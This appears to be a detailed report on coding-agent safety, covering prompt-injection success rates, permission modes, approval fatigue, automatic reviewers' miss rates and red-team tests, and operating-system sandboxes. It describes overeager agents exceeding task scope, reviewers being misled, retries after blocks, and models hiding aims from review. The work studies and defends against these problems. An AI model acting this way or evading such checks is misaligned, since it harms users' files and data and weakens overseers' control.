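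| Test | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Expected successes across 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10 |
| Claude models without a reviewer, Trajectory Labs | 0.09% | 9% | 9 |
| Codex with a reviewer, Trajectory Labs | 5.83% | 99.8% | 583 |
| Codex with Full Access, Trajectory Labs | 19.03% | Almost 100% | 1,903 |

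The third column depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Gray Swan measured a success rate of 5 to 6% after 100 attempts, lower than the formula's 9.5%, even though its attackers could adapt. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a true per-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% but give 5.8% after 100 attempts. The scenarios may also vary in difficulty, with a few that are fairly easy to attack and many where attacks almost never succeed. Repeated attempts on the hard ones would then add little to the overall success rate.

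The table omits Claude Code with its reviewer because a measured rate of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would allow around 40 successes across 10,000 users. But each scenario was run ten times, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent attacks. If the runs of each scenario always went the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

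The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but their distribution does. Thousands of users run the same model in the same client, so a planted text that works on one is likely to work on many others. An attacker can buy a subscription, try hundreds of versions in private and publish only the best. That version's success rate could be far above the benchmark average. If Rehberger's 80% success rate held for ordinary users, an attack that reached 10,000 of them before anyone noticed would succeed about 8,000 times.

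The harm an attack does depends heavily on how soon someone notices it. Repeated attempts against one company may raise an alarm, and a text that hijacks thousands of agents will probably attract attention quickly. The Nx, Cline and Cursor releases lasted between four and about 11 hours, but that was still long enough to reach many machines.

Those releases also show why an attacker might not use prompt injection. The malicious code in Nx ran during installation, so it did not have to get past a model's training. Models that resist planted text better would make attacks like Tenet's harder and might have protected Cline's publishing token, but they would not have helped people whose copy of Cursor installed the altered extension.

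## Who approves a command: people and automatic reviewers

When a coding agent proposes a command, the client can ask the user to approve it, have another model decide, or run it without review. Until 2026, users mostly chose between approving commands themselves and letting them run without review. Claude Code and Codex now both offer review by another model as well.

### Prompts, allow rules and bypass modes

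Claude Code has six permission modes, which differ in what the agent can do without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes them roughly like this:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the automatic reviewer approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
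| Auto | Nearly everything, unless the automatic reviewer blocks it |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the client refuses the rest |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no reviewer |

At a prompt in Manual mode, the user can approve the command, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar commands. Users can also add allow rules to a settings file to let matching commands run without a prompt. Deny rules block matching commands in every mode, and ask rules force a prompt even when the automatic reviewer is on.

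An allow rule can easily be broader than it looks. A rule for "npm test" covers one command, but a rule for anything that starts with "python" covers practically everything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

Bypass mode turns off almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine without internet access. The one remaining check, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, is for deletion commands aimed at places such as the home directory or the root of the disk. Claude Code asks the user about these commands and refuses them if nobody answers within two minutes. This would probably have stopped the December 2025 accident in which a stray "~/" wiped a home directory. But the check covers only two deletion commands, so a script that deletes the same folder another way gets past it. Users can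 also switch the check off with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex asks for approval. According to OpenAI, the "on-request" policy lets Codex work inside the sandbox and ask only when it needs to go beyond it. Under the "untrusted" policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and "never" removes the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Full access mode removes the sandbox's limits.

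### Approval fatigue

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Within weeks of launching the product, the company noticed that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, which it calls approval fatigue.

Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, against 3% of single commands. This suggests that people do object when they have something readable to judge. But people also reject plans because they would rather solve the problem another way, so some of the gap has nothing to do with safety.

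Settings files are stronger evidence, because they show users removing the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one; otherwise, about a quarter of users have such a rule.

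62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where the quality of the prompts hardly matters.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to full access, approve commands they don't fully understand, or write rules that are too broad. A "sizable minority" allowed every command that begins with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the protections off.

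Besides tiring users, approval prompts often leave out information needed to judge a command. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of damaged files. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script shows only the script's name, so even a careful user can't judge the script without opening the file.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. A vendor may therefore mistake tiredness for growing trust when it sees a long record of approvals. Experienced users have partly changed how they supervise. According to Anthropic, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can limit the damage from an agent that drifts off course over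 several minutes, but not from a single deletion that takes nine seconds.

### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic tested people by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

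The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them blocked the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. That gain is surprisingly small, since a person and a model might be expected to make different mistakes. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

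Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read them, which would exaggerate the fall.

Anthropic paid for the study and makes the product that did best in it. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command destroyed a folder, and someone paid to finish a task has little reason to stop and investigate. A programmer with years of work on the disk might do a good deal better than 13.6%. The comparison also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

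An independent experiment found a much higher figure for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and most of these participants allowed. Without it, the share blocked rises to about 68%.

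Yan's participants saw descriptions of actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, instead of shell commands. They made 18 decisions, and refusing was a normal part of the job, whereas the coding testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Still, they are good evidence that people can supervise agents, at least to some extent. A few readable prompts probably work much better than the prompts programmers get.

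But reducing the number of prompts didn't help by itself. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside its task, they approved it two times out of three.

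### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in what Anthropic calls auto mode. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, not just the ones that got it in August. An action goes through these steps:

1. **The user's rules.** Deny, ask and allow rules take effect first, with one important exception. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule for all Python commands, because the reviewer would otherwise never see the riskiest commands. The rules come back when the user leaves auto mode.
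2. **Exempt actions.** Reading files and editing files in the working folder need no review. Anthropic's reasoning is that a project's version history lets the user inspect and undo such edits. Certain files are not exempt, including shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, since a change there could make code run later.
3. **The fast filter.** Most shell commands and network requests go to a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the command runs.
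4. **The reasoning stage.** If the filter flags the command, the same model considers it again and reasons before it answers. This stage exists mainly to rescue harmless commands.
5. **After a block.** The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer's rules list dozens of actions to block, such as sending private data outside, changing live systems or destroying files that existed before the session. It must also treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the reviewer blocked Claude's attempt to assign a role with full control over the whole cloud account.

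The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive the results of commands. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both the results and the explanations, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

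The drawback is that the reviewer often lacks information about what a command will affect. Anthropic has since supplied some of it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a project, Claude Code now checks for such work and reports the result to the reviewer. It also reports whether an upload is going to a public or a private repository.

In the disk-cleaning example, the current rules would probably block the command that deletes "old_export" along with the cache, because the folder existed before the session and "get rid of what I don't need" doesn't name it. But the user can override the block by naming the action and the folder. Someone who has forgotten what is in "old_export" might well type "yes, delete old_export", and the reviewer, which never sees the folder's contents, would accept that as approval.

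Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the limit. The reviewer rereads the conversation at every check to find such limits, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long session. The OpenClaw user who lost more than 200 emails had the same problem. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

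### Error rates at each stage

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer, which then ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it lets through.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
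| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions. But it also overturns some correct blocks, so the miss rate on real overeager actions more than doubles. Anthropic accepted this because people would go back to bypass mode if the agent stopped for every twelfth command.

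The 17% is the most informative of these figures but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out any that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

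Gusto, a payroll company, found that about 10% of its sessions include at least one blocked action, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the automatic reviewer is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of about 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Some of Gusto's blocks may have prevented damage, but the percentage would be about the same if none had.

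Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks testing the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

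Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These include the ones Anthropic had worked from, so the results on the unseen attacks are better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to get through.

### Auto-review acts only at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released its reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Most of what the agent does stays inside the sandbox and runs without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main kinds of request, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections and edits outside the allowed folders.

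Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode, but instead went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it receives the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It could therefore look inside "old_export" before approving the deletion, although OpenAI says it rarely runs such checks. This access means that text planted in a file or web page can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

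When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases to measure how often the reviewer missed dangerous actions, because its real traffic contained too few of them. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. For the second figure, Trębacz and colleagues count only running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They explain that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. On a harder set of whole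 sessions, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1% of sessions.

The automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of convenience. It is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts users' approvals as correct, and users approve requests without reading them.

Auto-review causes so few interruptions because of the boundary, which also limits what the reviewer can prevent. If an agent wrecks files inside the folder it is allowed to change, no request reaches the reviewer. Most of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied were of this kind. Auto mode has a similar but smaller gap, because it reviews shell commands inside the folder but not file edits.

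### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 is the closest evidence on whether people come to less harm with a reviewer than without one, which test sets can't show. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose holders had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model score how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

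Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity it tested.

The difference is large, but Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. It recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people follow that advice, the sessions most able to cause serious harm will be manual, and manual approval will look worse than it is. The flagging could also distort the result. If the safety systems flag many auto mode sessions for minor reasons, such as a command the reviewer had already blocked, those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without making anyone safer.

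It is also unclear how much of the harm in the manual sessions came from commands that a person reviewed. Allow rules work in Manual mode, and a large share of users have very broad ones. Some of the 6.3% may therefore come from commands that a rule approved automatically, though the figure is still a fair criticism of Manual mode as people use it.

None of this evidence provides the accident rate missing from the reports of lost files. The 6.3% figure can't be converted to a rate for all sessions because Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions its systems flagged or how much harm they missed.

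### Independent tests with vague requests

Researchers without a stake in either product have found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague server-administration tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, 81.0% got through. This was partly because edits in the project folder were exempt from review, and they made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Agents often edited the underlying files when the proper command wasn't available. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions that did reach it.

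Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks in November. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. All three also blocked some legitimate actions, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could distinguish legitimate actions from out-of-scope ones.

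In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a limit that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands.

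Many of these misses are genuine by Anthropic's own standard, even though the reviewer had no way to find out the limit. Anthropic instructs its reviewer not to assume permission from a vague request, and gives almost the same situation as an example of what to block: a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the closest match, which might belong to someone else. But users would not tolerate a reviewer that blocked everything a vague request left open, and Claude Code's reviewer was already blocking 37% of the legitimate actions in this test.

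Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, vague request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, vague request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

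Claude Code's figure was 67% in this round and 54% in the first, for the same 24 actions. In a third round, its reviewer missed ten of them. A reviewer can evidently give different answers about the same command, so an agent that keeps retrying may eventually get approval. This is a good reason to limit the number of blocks.

A stronger reviewing model didn't solve the problem. Misses by Codex and Qwen Code did not fall. Claude Code's fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused at the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

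The experiment also helps to settle whether a reviewer should receive the results of earlier commands. With vague requests, adding them didn't reduce misses overall, which fits Anthropic's experience. When the request stated the limits, adding them greatly reduced misses for some tasks. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's number. The owner's name appears only in an earlier listing, which helps only if the reviewer knows that ownership matters. With the limits stated, the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations without the listing and 4% with it.

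Stating the limits helped most clearly before any review took place. When the agents reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key. An ordinary user may not think of every limit in advance, and one who knows to write "but not the photographs in old_export" would hardly need the warning.

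### Harm hidden behind an ordinary command

Clear instructions don't help when the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the contents of a file in the project. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

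Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks around this problem, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On another benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8% of tasks did. They ran Claude Code with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the results are evidence about the design, not about the product as Anthropic ships it.

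Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace. It then gives the reviewer a short report, including which files changed and whether the command tried to connect to the internet. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden dangers and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the varied ones. Caper blocked 2% of the harmless twins.

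Caper needs the network switched off or faked during the trial run, because no copy can bring back data that has left the machine. Malware could also detect the trial and delay any harmful actions until it is over. Even so, Caper addresses a weakness that neither better models nor more attentive users can fix, because both lack information about the command's effects.

### Comparing the published miss rates

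Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these figures don't show that OpenAI has the better reviewer. OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, each company decided for itself which actions ought to be blocked, and both have changed their reviewing models since. Auto-review also doesn't review actions inside Codex's sandbox, so a dangerous command there can't count as a miss, whereas the same command might count as one for auto mode.

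The independent tests avoid some of these problems but not all of them. In the November study each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, and Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions where Claude's proposed 24. A miss rate leaves that difference out, though it probably matters more to a user than how the reviewers scored. The number of bad actions that actually run depends on how many the agent proposes as well as on the share that gets through:

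harmful actions run = dangerous actions proposed × miss rate

This is also how Claude Code could withstand every attack in the Trajectory Labs test even though its reviewer missed most of the actions in the November test. The models in the Trajectory Labs test hardly ever responded to the planted instructions by proposing an action the reviewer needed to catch.

Both companies say their reviewers don't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that they don't expect this kind of system ever to give certainty. They add that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

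In March Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it said that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. Both statements can be true, because the August one is about typical users, who approve 97% of what they see.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In one study, people caught one dangerous command in seven, so this advice makes more sense if the prompts are rare. A user can leave auto mode on for routine work and write ask rules for a few commands, such as those that publish software. Nobody has yet measured how well people catch dangerous commands when they see three prompts a day instead of a hundred.

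## Sandboxes and virtual machines on the user's computer

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, so it can prevent damage even if the person or model that reviewed the command beforehand made a mistake. It also works when the text of a command doesn't reveal what the command will do, because the limits apply to the command's actions.

### How an operating system confines a command

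To open a file or contact a website, a program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks whether the user's account has permission. A sandbox adds a second check, against rules set for a particular process, and a request has to pass both checks. If the user may delete the family photographs but the sandbox doesn't allow changes to the folder that holds them, a sandboxed program that tries to delete them gets an error.

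Most clients let sandboxed commands write only to the project folder, or workspace, and to a folder for temporary files. The simplest network rule is to block all access. A client can instead force all connections through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to approved sites. Claude Code does this, according to Anthropic's documentation. A command that doesn't use the proxy can't reach the network, so plain SSH connections and most database programs fail even when the user has approved the server.

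Every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits the command's limits. One command can start hundreds of processes. A package manager, for instance, runs install scripts, which may run compilers. Inheritance satisfies Lampson's transitivity rule for all of these programs. But it doesn't affect programs already running outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's rules also have to limit which of those a command can contact.

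File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's server login keys to an attacker, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### What each operating system provides

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The client writes a profile that states what a command may read, change and connect to, and macOS enforces it on the command and everything the command starts. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, which means that it discourages programmers from relying on it, though Chrome still does. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explain why Cursor chose it anyway. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and containers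 would have limited agents to Linux programs. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

Linux has several tools that a client can combine. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing, and can disconnect the command from the network. Landlock lets a program without administrator rights restrict which files and network ports it and its child processes can use. Seccomp can block whole types of system call, but it can't easily filter those calls by file. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp. Cursor normally uses Landlock with seccomp.

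When OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex on Windows, none of the existing Windows tools suited a coding agent. Wiesen explains why in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer is for apps whose access needs are known in advance, unlike a coding agent's. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, cut off from the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Windows can also label a program as less trusted, but giving Codex access to the project folder this way would have given every other low-trust program on the machine access too.

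OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex tried to block network access by changing settings that most internet tools use. A program could ignore those settings, so OpenAI redesigned the sandbox. Codex now creates separate Windows accounts to run its commands, and the Windows firewall blocks internet access for one of them. Windows also makes an extra check before each write. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

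Microsoft has since built a more general solution, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview in June, and MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). An agent's developer specifies what the agent can access, and Windows enforces those limits. MXC can isolate a single process or a whole session, which has its own account and is separate from the user's desktop and clipboard. OpenClaw and GitHub's Copilot CLI had adopted MXC by June. Microsoft also plans to offer small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research on models learning to escape from sandboxes.

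### Installing a package with Codex

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a charting library to a website. In a folder under version control, Codex recommends a mode called workspace-write, in which commands can change files in the workspace but can't use the network, together with the "on-request" approval policy. The work would go roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Does Codex ask the user? |
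|---|---|---|
| Read the project's list of packages | Succeeds | No |
| Add the library to the list | Succeeds, because the file is in the workspace | No |
| Run the package manager | Fails, because it can't reach the registry | No |
| Run it again with network access | Succeeds if the user approves | Yes |
| Run the package's install script | Runs with the access the user has just approved | No |
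| Run the website's tests | Succeeds, unless a test needs the internet | No |
| Record the change in Git | Fails at first, because Git's own folder is read-only | Yes |

Codex may skip the failed attempt and ask for network access straight away. Either way, the prompt comes before the riskiest step, running a stranger's code. But the user can't tell from the prompt whether the package is safe. Its name might be one that the model invented and an attacker registered, or it might be a real package with a worm in it.

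The user may also approve more access than the installation needs. If Codex runs the approved command outside the sandbox, the install script can change anything the user's account can change, even though the package manager only needed to reach one website.

A user can instead turn on network access for sandboxed commands and list the sites those commands may contact. The install script still can't write outside the workspace. The site list is a separate feature that is off by default, and turning on the network without it gives sandboxed commands unrestricted internet access. Package managers often keep a cache in the home folder, so the installation may still fail until the user makes that folder writable.

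The hosted version of Codex installs packages while connected to the internet, then removes any stored secrets and, by default, goes offline before the agent starts. A malicious install script could still read those secrets before Codex removes them.

In Cursor, the same installation would normally need no approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists nearly 100 addresses that sandboxed commands can reach by default, including the main package registries and github.com. This default access spares the user a prompt that would have been hard to judge, but it also lets a malicious install script send data to GitHub, where anyone can create a repository. The malware in the Nx packages uploaded stolen files to public GitHub repositories.

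### Defaults in the main clients

The table compares four clients as of autumn 2026, except that the Codex entries come from documentation dated June. Zed is a code editor with its own agent.

| Client | Sandbox by default | What sandboxed commands can read | Network | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | The whole computer, including most credential files | Each new site needs approval | File and web tools, hooks, local tool servers |
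| Codex | On | Almost everything | Off | Tool servers |
| Cursor | On, for commands that can run in it | Files inside and outside the workspace | Nearly 100 approved addresses | Tool servers and web fetching |
| Zed | On | Most of the file system | Off | Every tool except the terminal and web fetching |

All four let sandboxed commands read nearly everything, because programming tools keep their libraries and settings all over the disk. On Windows, even simple commands would have failed if OpenAI had not given its sandbox accounts access to the user's own folders, which usually also contain the user's cloud keys.

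Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide from commands. In the company's February exercise, the default sandbox would have let Claude read the employee's cloud keys, so only the sandbox's limit on network connections could have stopped it from sending them. That limit is weaker in bypass mode, where Claude Code allows connections to unlisted sites unless someone has locked the list.

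Users can limit what commands can read. Since October, Cursor has had a setting that requires approval for reading files outside the workspace. According to OpenAI's documentation on permissions, Codex users can make chosen files unreadable. Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving a sandboxed command a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential only in requests to sites the user has chosen, so the command can use the credential without ever having it. But masking requires the proxy to decrypt the command's traffic, which it doesn't do by default. On a Mac, masking works for environment variables but not for files.

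The last column of the table matters most for Claude Code. Its built-in file tools can't run arbitrary programs, so leaving them outside the sandbox is less serious than it sounds, but it can still mislead users. If a user makes a file unreadable to sandboxed commands, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule blocks it. Hooks and local tool servers are a bigger gap because they run with the user's full access.

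Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the command sandbox alone isn't sufficient when nobody is watching the agent. It suggests containers, virtual machines or a sandbox runtime. The runtime, which is still in beta, puts the same kind of boundary as the command sandbox around all of Claude Code.

Turning the sandbox on may not fully protect a user. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The sandbox also doesn't support Windows directly, so Windows users have to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment such as WSL2 to use it.

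When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can also ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user decides, in auto mode the automatic reviewer decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, which makes the broad rules many users have written more dangerous than they look. A strict setting turns these retries off.

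### The cost of a lightweight sandbox

Agents run many short commands, so a slow-starting sandbox would be annoying. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured how much delay a sandbox has to add. Sandlock is a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may change. When a decision depends on what the command is doing, such as which server it is trying to contact, seccomp pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor program.

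Wang and Zheng ran their tests on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command that prints one line of text, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. For an agent that runs 200 commands, Sandlock would add about one second and Docker about 50, if Docker started a new container every time. A client can instead keep one container open for a whole session, so that most of Docker's delay occurs only once.

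Redis, a widely used database program, handled about 75,000 requests a second both with and without Sandlock. In Docker it ran at about 76% of its normal speed. On connections that the supervisor had to check, Sandlock increased the time for a message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, whereas Docker added no delay. This wouldn't noticeably slow an agent, since a single request to a model takes at least a tenth of a second.

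There is less evidence on security. Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included denying access to a private folder and refusing a connection to an unlisted server. The checks tested whether the rules worked as written and did not include attempts to break out. Wang and Zheng treat flaws in the Linux kernel as out of scope, because a sandboxed command shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. They still recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers. Sandlock's memory limit is good enough for buggy programs but weaker against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the machine.

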